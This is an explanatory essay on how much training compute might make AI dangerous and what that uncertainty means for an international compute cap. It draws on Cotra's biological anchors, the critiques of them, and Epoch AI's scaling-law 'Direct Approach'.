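# Estimating how much training compute makes AI dangerous, and what the uncertainty means for a compute cap

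## What is being estimated, and why a compute cap depends on it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as one multiplication. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Governments have therefore written training compute into AI regulation, and some proposed treaties would go further and prohibit any training run above a fixed size, a limit called a compute cap. The right number for a cap depends on how much training compute is enough to produce a dangerous model, which nobody has measured.

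### Counting operations

FLOP measure an amount of work, not a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of the NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Each step up in the exponent is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. At full speed, 5,300 of these chips would take a week to reach 10^24 FLOP and nearly two years to reach 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips would cost about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, at 2024 prices.

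The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to estimate training compute. They can multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the share of that peak the chips achieve. Or, for some large language models, they can multiply six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. This second method is an approximation for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. It gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The Commission accepts an error of 30% in these estimates, which is far smaller than the uncertainty of several orders of magnitude about where danger starts.

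There is more disagreement about what to count in the total. The Commission includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer throws away. It excludes failed experiments and the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Excluding the parent's compute would matter a good deal under a cap, because the smaller model gains ability from the parent that its own total does not reflect. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large general dataset. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below include post-training, meaning everything after pretraining.

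### Why limit an input

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, has drafted an example treaty that limits training compute rather than dangerous capabilities themselves. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why. Developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then a dangerous model would already exist and might be impossible to contain. They can calculate the compute before they start, and inspectors can check it from outside by monitoring chips, without reading anyone's code or data.

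Compute tracks danger only loosely. In Heim and Koessler's account, more compute lowers a model's loss (its average prediction error), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these links is loose, and they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Some people, including Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, think compute is becoming a worse guide to the frontier; he disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

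The best-known regulatory compute thresholds trigger scrutiny. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and its developer takes on extra duties. A US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A cap forbids the run altogether. If negotiators set it too high, someone may build the dangerous model, but a cap that is too low bans harmless models that nobody will ever get to examine.

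### Danger-onset compute

A compute cap depends on danger-onset compute (C*). This is the least training compute a competent developer would need to produce a model with a specified dangerous capability, using the methods available at a specified date.

Once those details are settled, C* is a single number. Nobody knows it, so analysts treat it as a random variable and spread probability over the values it might have. The probabilities describe their ignorance; they do not imply that the requirement changes from one run to the next. The useful function is

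F(c) = P(C* ≤ c),

the chance that a run of size c is already enough. An analyst who sets F(10^25) at 0.2 sees a one-in-five chance that a competent developer with 10^25 FLOP could build the dangerous model. "Could" is the operative word, since the developer would still have to want to. F never falls as c grows. It need not climb all the way to 1, either: someone who doubts that current methods can ever yield the capability will keep some probability back for "no amount is enough".

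Analysts usually work with the exponent, log10 C*, because their uncertainty about C* spans factors of ten rather than fixed amounts of FLOP. On that scale, the step from 10^24 to 10^25 is as wide as the step from 10^26 to 10^27.

### Four things to fix first

The question "How much compute is dangerous?" cannot be answered until four conditions are specified, each of which can change C* substantially.

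The estimate depends on which capability is being considered. Helping a novice make a biological weapon is a different task from automating AI research, and there is no reason to expect both to need the same compute. The revoked US order accounted for this difference by setting its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, but at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

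The date of the methods matters because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without the improvements shared across the field during that period, a score from the end of it would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. So C* falls over time, and F(c) rises for any fixed c. A treaty that also restricts research would slow the decline in C*. MIRI's stated gamble is therefore that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence given the algorithms and data that exist before the agreement.

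How much a model gets out of its compute also depends on the developer's skill. Among smaller models, Mertens and colleagues found some developers up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. Even after they controlled for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. Part of that gap may reflect specialisation rather than general skill. On a set of hard mathematics problems the same gap was 186-fold, which suggests that some developers had aimed at mathematics. Specialisation would still matter for a cap, because a developer could aim at a dangerous capability too.

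The last condition is what resources the developer may use after pretraining. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, many post-training and prompting methods improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Inference compute, the computation used to run a finished model, adds to these gains. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let up to 12 frontier models read and write far more text than usual test settings allow, mostly 10 to 1,000 times as much. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including cybersecurity, and newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets. A finding that a model cannot do something may therefore only mean that it could not do it on the budget tested. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests,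 with illustrative rather than measured figures, that a capability needing 10^26 training FLOP in a single pass might need only 10^24 if the model can sample repeatedly or reason at length.

A hypothetical model illustrates these conditions together. A developer of ordinary skill trains it with 10^26 FLOP, using the methods of early 2023. With no post-training and a single attempt, it barely completes some dangerous task, so C* under those conditions is 10^26 FLOP. The table changes one condition at a time and keeps the model the same.

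| What changes | C* becomes | log10 C* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10^26 | 26 |
| The methods date from late 2024 (7.5 times as efficient, from Mertens and colleagues) | 1.3 × 10^25 | 25.1 |
| The developer is 61 times as efficient (the top of their range) | 1.6 × 10^24 | 24.2 |
| The developer adds post-training worth a fivefold gain | 2 × 10^25 | 25.3 |
| The developer spends heavily on inference (Ansari's illustration) | 10^24 | 24 |
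| The capability is a harder one, which this model fails to show | above 10^26 | above 26 |

The reductions overlap, so multiplying them would count some of the same gains twice. It would bring C* down to about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, what two or three A100s do in a week. Good fine-tuning is part of what makes a developer skilled, and Mertens and colleagues scored models that had already been fine-tuned. The 61-fold figure also comes from smaller models and may not carry over to a run of 10^26 FLOP. The table does show how two careful people can give answers two orders of magnitude apart without disagreeing about any fact, because they are estimating C* under different conditions.

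### Effective compute

Forecasters often combine the date and the developer's skill into one quantity called effective compute, which is physical FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods relative to those of a base year. If a developer uses 10^26 physical FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as the base year's, the run counts as 10^27 effective FLOP, because training an equally good model with base-year methods would have taken 10^27 physical FLOP.

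A cap requires converting effective FLOP into physical FLOP, which inspectors can count. If danger starts at 10^27 effective FLOP and better methods make training ten times as efficient, then it starts at 10^26 physical FLOP.

Heim and Koessler note that researchers disagree on which measure of "equally good" to use for effective compute, and on whether to apply it before or after post-training. They advise regulators not to rely on effective compute for now, partly because nobody can determine it until the model exists. Efficiency gains also vary with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of pretraining methods, concludes that gains measured at large scales can substantially overstate those available at small ones. If that holds, better methods would erode a low cap more slowly than the headline rates imply. Mertens and colleagues have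 weak evidence against this, since developers who focus on smaller models seemed to get more from each FLOP.

### From a number to a distribution

With the conditions fixed, an analyst can draw the remaining uncertainty about C* as a probability curve over its exponent. An illustrative choice is a normal distribution for log10 C*, centred on 27 with a standard deviation of 2. The median of C* is then 10^27 FLOP, so F(10^27) is 0.5 and C* is as likely to lie below that value as above it. Other quantiles are defined the same way for other probabilities. The 10% quantile, for example, is the run size at which F reaches 0.1, here about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Values far below the median make up the lower tail, where training becomes dangerous at unexpectedly little compute. In this example, the probability that C* lies below 10^24 FLOP is about 7%, and the probability that it lies below 10^23 is about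 2%.

Negotiators need the lower tail much more than they need the median. Suppose they will accept a 5% chance that a run exactly at the cap is enough. They want the 5% quantile, which is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three orders of magnitude below the median. Now keep the median and halve the standard deviation to 1. The 5% quantile jumps to about 2 × 10^25, and the probability below 10^24 drops from 7% to roughly 0.1%. Two analysts with the same best guess and the same tolerance for risk can thus want caps that differ by a factor of 44, purely because one of them is less sure. (The mean is no use here. For the wider curve it comes to about 4 × 10^31 FLOP, because a few enormous values swamp the rest.)

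Analysts hold roughly five views on where the real curve lies and whether it is worth drawing. Some use the human brain and evolution to bound the compute required. Others extrapolate scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute, to get an upper bound. A third group follows measured trends in what models can do and concludes that danger is near. MIRI and others think nobody knows the requirement, so the number must be chosen out of caution. A fifth group thinks training compute no longer tracks danger well enough for any number to work. They disagree about how fast C* falls, which dangerous capability comes first, how much probability to put on values far below the median, and how far to trust expert judgement where forecasting models give no reliable answer.

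## The view that brains and evolution bound the requirement

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, and researchers have long used it to guess how much computation a machine would need. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on the number of operations the brain performs each second. He later moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Moravec compared processing speeds but did not account for the computation needed for training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much computation it took to "train" the brain, and produced the first full probability distribution over training FLOP.

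Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the training compute required for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would affect the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed the methods of 2020, plus two to five years of engineering effort. Her curve is therefore a version of F(c) for a very demanding capability and an early date.

### Six anchors

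Each anchor is a hypothesis about which biological quantity the training requirement resembles. Cotra gave each one a distribution, then weighted it by how likely she thought it was to be right.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's speed; feedback every 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
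| Genome | The brain's speed; one parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's speed; feedback every 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's speed; feedback every 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | All six are too low | not estimated | 10% |

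These are the figures in Part 3 of her report. A summary by the research group Epoch AI swaps the weights for the short and long horizons.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate. If a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, it performs 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, mainly because machines learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about a hundred lifetimes of reading and was still much less useful than a person in most jobs. A later adjustment raised the median by another factor of ten.

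For the evolution anchor, Cotra started with the age of the first neurons, roughly 600 million years, or about 10^16 seconds. Most of our ancestors over that time were tiny, so she took the nematode, a small worm, as typical. She assumed that each animal performed 10^4 FLOP a second and that 10^21 of them were alive at any moment. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP a second, which comes to 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. Large brains barely affect the total, since all the humans alive today add only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP a second. She put a good deal of probability below 10^41 because engineers can avoid some of evolution's waste, such as needlessly large populations and noisy selection.

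The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They use the brain to set the size of the model, then estimate how much training a network of that size would need:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person processes in a second. P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points it must learn from. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

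Cotra allowed ten times the brain's speed, in case human designs are less efficient, so F is 10^16. Judging by existing networks, she expected a model running at that speed to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. In a worked example elsewhere in the report she sets K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, which here gives about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. The middle of the medium-horizon range is about 32,000 seconds, or nearly nine hours. Multiplying these together gives

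10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

Cotra used full distributions rather than central values, and her median was about seven times lower, which is a small difference for this kind of estimate.

The horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty. The same calculation gives 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for a horizon of one second and about 2 × 10^38 for a horizon of one year. Her case for long horizons is that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, and it might take about as long to tell which of two models learns better. The case for shorter horizons is that a model that predicts text gets feedback on every word, and what it learns may transfer to longer tasks. People can also break long tasks into short steps, or reward early moves that they expect to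 help later.

### The combined curve

Cotra combined the distributions in proportion to their weights. The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, and each anchor's distribution is also wide. The combined distribution has a median of around 10^34 or 10^35 FLOP. Because she held back 10% of the weight, F(c) levels off near 0.9 even for extremely large training runs.

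Before combining the anchors, she reduced the probability that each one gave to low amounts of compute. She set the probability below 10^23 FLOP to zero, because DeepMind had already used that much to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, and the result was not transformative. Between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP she reduced the probability by an amount that shrank as compute rose, on the argument that companies could afford such runs and would have paid for them if they expected a transformative model. The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. This hardly matters for forecasting a date around 2050, but it matters a lot for a compute cap, because the proposed limits fall between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP.

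In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for TAI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that she now thought a model would only need to automate most of machine-learning research, since the resulting systems could quickly develop the other capabilities. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. Coding models trained on short horizons might automate machine-learning research without learning new skills as efficiently as people do. She also gave significant weight to a new anchor, "GPT-N", which is roughly a language model scaled up to the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second.

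The update gives dates but no new distribution over FLOP. Still, cutting the horizon from nine hours to one second lowers the requirement by four and a half orders of magnitude. A model for one field should also be smaller than a model for all fields.

### From transformative AI to danger onset

Danger-onset compute (C*) differs from Cotra's target in several ways, and most of them move the curve down.

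A dangerous capability can be much narrower than TAI. A model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid without raising the world's growth rate tenfold, which is roughly what Cotra required of a transformative model. A narrower capability can also take far less compute to train. In the same report, Cotra estimated that training a model to master an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about nine orders of magnitude below her medium-horizon median for TAI. That estimate assumes a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size.

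A model also doesn't need the full breadth of human ability to be dangerous, so a dangerous model could be smaller. Training compute falls faster than model size, because a smaller model uses less compute on each data point and also needs fewer data points. In Cotra's formula, a model a hundred times smaller takes about 4,000 times less compute to train.

Training methods have also improved since 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reports that John Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's model, and in a later version of it, with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected training to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but it became about 3 times as efficient. Over six years, that compounds to a factor of roughly 700, compared with the factor of about 5 that her rate implies.

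Changing one assumption after another in the neural-network sum shows the combined effect:

| Assumptions so far | Training FLOP |
|---|---|
| Brain-sized model, nine-hour horizon, 2020 methods | 2 × 10^35 |
| The horizon is one second | 6.5 × 10^30 |
| The model is also a hundred times smaller | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| The methods are also those of late 2026 | 2 × 10^24 |

The bottom row shows that Cotra's own formula can produce a number close to MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP without any single extreme assumption. It is not an estimate of C*. The hundredfold reduction in size is illustrative, because nobody has measured how large a model any given dangerous task requires. If the answer were a tenth of a brain instead of a hundredth, the last figure would be about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The efficiency gains also may not apply equally to every task.

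Two corrections raise the requirement. C* assumes the methods of a stated date, whereas Cotra allowed a few more years of work on methods. Also, as Cotra acknowledged in her update, a 2022 study found that training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, rather than to that number raised to the power 0.8. This raises the requirement for a brain-sized model about tenfold. Neither correction comes close to offsetting the reductions in the table.

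The cut at the bottom of the curve also needs rethinking. It assumes that companies pursue profit, but a company earns nothing by discovering that its model could help someone build a weapon. So in 2020, the lack of a lucrative product at 10^24 FLOP was decent evidence that TAI needed more compute, but much weaker evidence that dangerous AI did. Today an analyst would do better to test existing models.

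### Does biology say anything about machines?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). His main objection was that brains and machines use computation in different ways. Evolution searches blindly over genomes, while engineers understand some of what they are doing and can change the method. He therefore argued that we can infer almost nothing about how much computation a machine will need from how much biology used, and that nobody can learn how to convert one into the other until someone has built the machine. He also expected new ideas to make the calculation obsolete before anyone could afford runs of the size Cotra described.

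*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, by Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, argues that most of this critique attacks assumptions the report explicitly does not make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he grants that Cotra's model "acts as if" developers will build TAI by brute-force trial and error and compute is the only real obstacle. He thinks both assumptions are probably false, and that a breakthrough could make the requirement far lower. But once people can afford the largest runs anyone can imagine needing, he would be surprised if they still had not succeeded. He put the chance of TAI by 2060 at 50%, and said he would struggle to sympathise with anyone below 25% or above 75%.

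This is a good defence of the anchors as an upper bound, but a cap needs a lower bound. Knowing that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough does not help a negotiator decide whether 10^24 is safe. If anything, the comparison with the brain is discouraging, because Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by adulthood, which is the same as MIRI's limit. The brain does start with whatever evolution built into it, and nobody knows how to give a machine the same start. But the comparison offers no reason to think that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a dangerous AI.

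Cotra's premises have held up better than Yudkowsky expected. Alexander finds that no new paradigm had arrived by 2026 and that progress since 2020 has still looked like growth in effective compute. He also says Yudkowsky was right about the dates. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because somebody found something better, and the first now looks likely.

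Cotra checked her framework for large errors by comparing AI models with animals. It implies that the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which seemed about right to her. If the true requirement were ten orders of magnitude higher, those models should have been nowhere near as capable as even a fruit fly, and if it were ten orders lower, they should have matched primates or large birds. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* cites an attempt to compare AI with honeybees, which found that the bees' most impressive abilities seemed within reach of existing systems.

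This is weak evidence. GPT-3 writes passable essays and a mouse finds food and raises young, so it is hard to say what it means for GPT-3 to be less capable than a mouse. The check also depends on Cotra's assumption about how the compute requirement grows with model size, so it mostly tests her estimate of the size. Even if the check works perfectly, it excludes only errors of about ten orders of magnitude, and an error of nine would be enough to ruin a cap.

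### The weights and the evolution figure

Cotra acknowledges that her weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. Forecasters in a later tournament estimated some other inputs to her model, but not this distribution. Alexander points out that the weights have little effect on the forecast date. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes it.

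That reassurance does not apply to the lower tail. Half of the lifetime anchor's probability lies below 10^28 FLOP, so with a weight of 5% it adds 2.5 percentage points to F(10^28). With a weight of 10%, it would add 5 points and use up a 5% risk tolerance before the other anchors added anything. Someone who finds the lifetime anchor only slightly more plausible than Cotra did would want a noticeably lower cap.

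The rule for combining the anchors matters even more. Cotra's weighted mixture makes sense if one hypothesis is right and the others are wrong. The discussion of *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* raises other possibilities. If the anchors describe separate routes that would each work, the requirement is set by the route that needs the least compute. If they are noisy measurements of the same quantity, an analyst should average them and give the more precise ones more weight. Suppose two independent estimates have medians of 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The 5% quantile is about 10^26 FLOP if the route needing less compute sets the requirement, 10^27 under an equal mixture and 10^31 under the precision-weighted average. Averaging the anchors looks hard to justify because they do not measure the same thing.

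Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP is the most heavily disputed number, but it matters least. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects criticisms of it. Several critics objected that Cotra counted the animals' brains but not the environment they evolved in. One estimated that simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10^60 FLOP. Another converted the solar energy reaching the Earth into computation at the theoretical limit of efficiency and got 10^45. The figure may also be subject to a selection effect. Observers exist only on planets where evolution produced intelligence, so ours may have been lucky, and a typical attempt might take up to a million times as much computation. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the energy efficiency of the human body and got an upper bound of 2 × 10^40.

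This matters for forecasting dates, because the evolution anchor supports the longest timelines. But a cap will sit at least ten orders of magnitude below all of these figures, so F(10^26) is practically the same whether evolution needed 10^40 or 10^60 FLOP. Only the weight given to the anchor affects F(10^26). In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn cut that weight from 10% to 3% because he considers evolution an inefficient way to search, which leaves more probability for the anchors that require less compute.

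### Beside the models of 2026

If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP with current methods is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 methods. Such a run is larger than those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. On Cotra's original curve, 7 × 10^28 FLOP is just above the median of the lifetime anchor and about two orders of magnitude below the median of the short-horizon anchor. She would have given such a run only a small chance of producing TAI. Today's models are consistent with her estimate, since TAI has not arrived.

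Her dates now look too late, largely because she underestimated how fast methods would improve. Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into researcher Tom Davidson's later version of the model, and its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander notes that 2030 matches what many people in the field now expect. This match is mild evidence for the compute requirement at the model's core, but much weaker evidence than a match with actual events would be.

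The horizon assumptions can be tested more directly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra cites an estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person around 12 hours. She had expected models to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and this one came out early in the year. Alexander concludes that the seconds-long anchor is now "ruled out", because models have mastered tasks of that length without becoming generally intelligent. That seems to confuse the length of task a model can finish after training with Cotra's horizon, which is how much experience the model needs between useful signals during training. Models that learned largely by predicting the next word can now do a day's programming, which suggests that long tasks do not always need long training horizons. Cotra's 45% weight on medium and long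 horizons looks too high today, at least for software.

If the adjustments above are even roughly right, the median of Cotra's distribution is at least seven orders of magnitude too high for a narrow capability and current methods. Taken at face value, the distribution is therefore a poor guide to how much compute makes AI dangerous. Its formula is still useful because anyone using it to argue for a lower or higher number has to say which input they would change. The most important input now is the size of model a dangerous task requires, and the comparison with brains is almost no help in estimating it.

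## The view that scaling laws give an upper bound

Cotra used the brain to guess how large a transformative model would have to be. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) instead uses measurements of language models. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, objected that nobody could test the biological anchors against anything short of human-level AI, and they wanted a method that researchers could check by experiment. Epoch AI calls their method the Direct Approach.

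Their central assumption is that "indistinguishability implies competence". If an expert judge cannot tell a model's long outputs from a skilled person's, the model must be able to do the work, because incompetence would show in the outputs. In chess, for example, most games end well before 250 moves, so if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a model from another grandmaster, the model probably plays about as well as one. The compute needed to fool the judge is then an upper bound on the compute needed to acquire the skill. The true requirement may be lower, since a model can learn a skill without copying anyone. For transformative AI, they chose science as the skill and the research paper as the output.

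### From prediction error to a fooled judge

The calculation starts from a scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, usually called Chinchilla after the model trained to test it:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

L is the loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. Barnett and Besiroglu treat E as the unpredictability of human writing, since even a perfect model can't predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next. The sum of the other two terms is the reducible loss, R.

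On that reading, R is also the average evidence, in nats, that each token gives about whether a person or the model wrote the text. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

An ideal judge would know exactly how likely the person and the model each are to write any given token. The judge starts at even odds, updates after every token, and stops on reaching 90% confidence either way, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or 2.2 nats of evidence. The judge reaches the wrong answer one time in ten, so the average net evidence at the stopping point is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76 nats. The ideal judge therefore needs 1.76 / R tokens on average.

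People are worse at this. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge moves in the same direction as the ideal one but more slowly, by a constant slowdown factor s. The number of tokens a human judge needs, k, is then

k = s × 1.76 / R, which rearranges to R = 1.76 × s / k.

An analyst chooses a slowdown and the length of text over which the model must fool the judge, then calculates the loss the model has to reach. The required loss is lower for a longer text and higher for a worse judge.

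The last step converts loss into FLOP. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and reaching a given R takes the fewest operations when α·A·N^(−α) equals β·B·D^(−β).

### One case at the medians

Epoch AI published the inputs alongside an interactive forecasting model. The scaling law has A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The 80% interval for k runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which puts its median near 21,000. The slowdown has a median of 53.1.

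1. An ideal judge would need 21,000 / 53.1, or about 397 tokens.
2. The reducible loss must therefore be 1.76 / 397, or about 0.0044 nats per token.
3. At the cheapest split, 0.0020 of that comes from the model's limited size, so N = (306 / 0.0020)^(1/0.34) ≈ 1.8 × 10^15 parameters.
4. The other 0.00243 comes from limited data, so D = (411 / 0.00243)^(1/0.28) ≈ 4.7 × 10^18 tokens.
5. Training takes 6 × N × D ≈ 5 × 10^34 FLOP, or about 10^34.7.

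This is close to the median of Cotra's distribution, although the two calculations share almost no inputs. The training data would be over a million times larger than the 3.3 trillion tokens in the European Commission's example.

The same constants give a reducible loss of about 0.23 nats for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter. A judge with the median slowdown would therefore need about 400 tokens, or 300 words, to recognise its writing. A model would need to reduce that loss about fiftyfold to produce 21,000 convincing tokens.

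### Two adjustments, and Barnett's own curve

Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI shifted the whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP by multiplying each value's distance from that point, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. This moves the median from 9.7 orders of magnitude above 10^25 to 6.9 above it, or about 10^32 FLOP. Epoch AI made this adjustment because it judged that the bound is unlikely to exceed the true requirement by more than a few orders of magnitude if AI keeps developing along current lines, but the derivation gives no specific reason to use 5/7.

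Correcting for an upper bound should never raise an estimate, but this adjustment raises values below 10^25 FLOP. For example, 10^20 becomes 10^21.4. This matters for a compute cap because it slightly reduces the probability assigned to values below 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI would set its limit.

The other adjustment accounts for TAI not having arrived by 2023, when the largest training runs used about 10^25 FLOP. The uncertainty in k and s alone puts about 8% of the raw distribution below that level. Epoch AI treated the arrival of TAI as a random event that becomes more frequent as training runs grow. The rate rises with the 0.3 power of compute and reaches about one arrival a year when runs match the requirement. Epoch AI then assumed eight years of runs at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25, all without TAI. This also makes a requirement just above 10^25 less likely, as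 it should, whereas simply deleting the part of the distribution below 10^25 would leave an abrupt jump there.

On these assumptions, a requirement of 10^24 FLOP keeps about 5% of its original weight, 10^25 keeps 22%, 10^27 keeps 68%, and 10^32 keeps nearly all of it. The power of 0.3 is a free choice that sets how gradually the weights change. As with Cotra's cut, the absence of TAI is much weaker evidence about narrower dangers.

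In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett gives his own distribution for TAI rather than adopting the model's output. He centres it near 10^32 FLOP with 2023 methods, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If that distribution is normal in the exponent, its 5% quantile is about 10^27 FLOP, and a run of 10^26 FLOP has a 2% chance of being enough for TAI. If methods have since become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP today is equivalent to nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP with 2023 methods, and its chance rises to 7% or 8%.

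His curve is much narrower than the method justifies. The published ranges for k and s imply a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude before any adjustment, and about five after the 5/7 scaling, so his confidence must come partly from something other than the method.

### Which inputs move the answer

Only the scaling law comes from experiments. Epoch AI got k and the slowdown by polling its own staff, and describes the slowdown as perhaps the most subjective input. The staff had the length of a scientific paper as an anchor for k, which Epoch AI puts at about 5,600 tokens on average, but their median estimate of k was nearly four times that.

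The table changes one input at a time and leaves out both adjustments.

| Input changed | Training FLOP |
|---|---|
| None (published medians) | 10^34.7 |
| k is 2,000 tokens (10th percentile) | 10^28.0 |
| k is 222,000 tokens (90th percentile) | 10^41.4 |
| Slowdown is 290 (85th percentile) | 10^29.9 |
| Slowdown is 9.84 (15th percentile) | 10^39.5 |
| β is 0.33 instead of 0.28 | 10^31.9 |
| All constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 10^32.5 |

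The length of text changes the answer most, by 13 orders of magnitude across its 80% interval, and the slowdown changes it by about 12 across its own 80% interval. The calculation depends only on their ratio, so the two polled guesses amount to one guess about how many tokens an ideal judge should need.

The answer is so sensitive because loss falls very slowly with compute. With these exponents, compute grows as the 6.5th power of k / s, so doubling the length multiplies the compute by about 90. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives the same figure for halving a model's error rate under Chinchilla scaling.

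The last row of the table refers to *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's data points from a published chart and refitted the law. A lead author of DeepMind's study confirmed that its software had stopped before finding the best fit. The refitted constants lower the median case by a factor of about 170. The paper also shows that Epoch AI's value of 306 for A should have been 406.4 even on DeepMind's own fit. Correcting that alone would raise the answer to 10^35.1.

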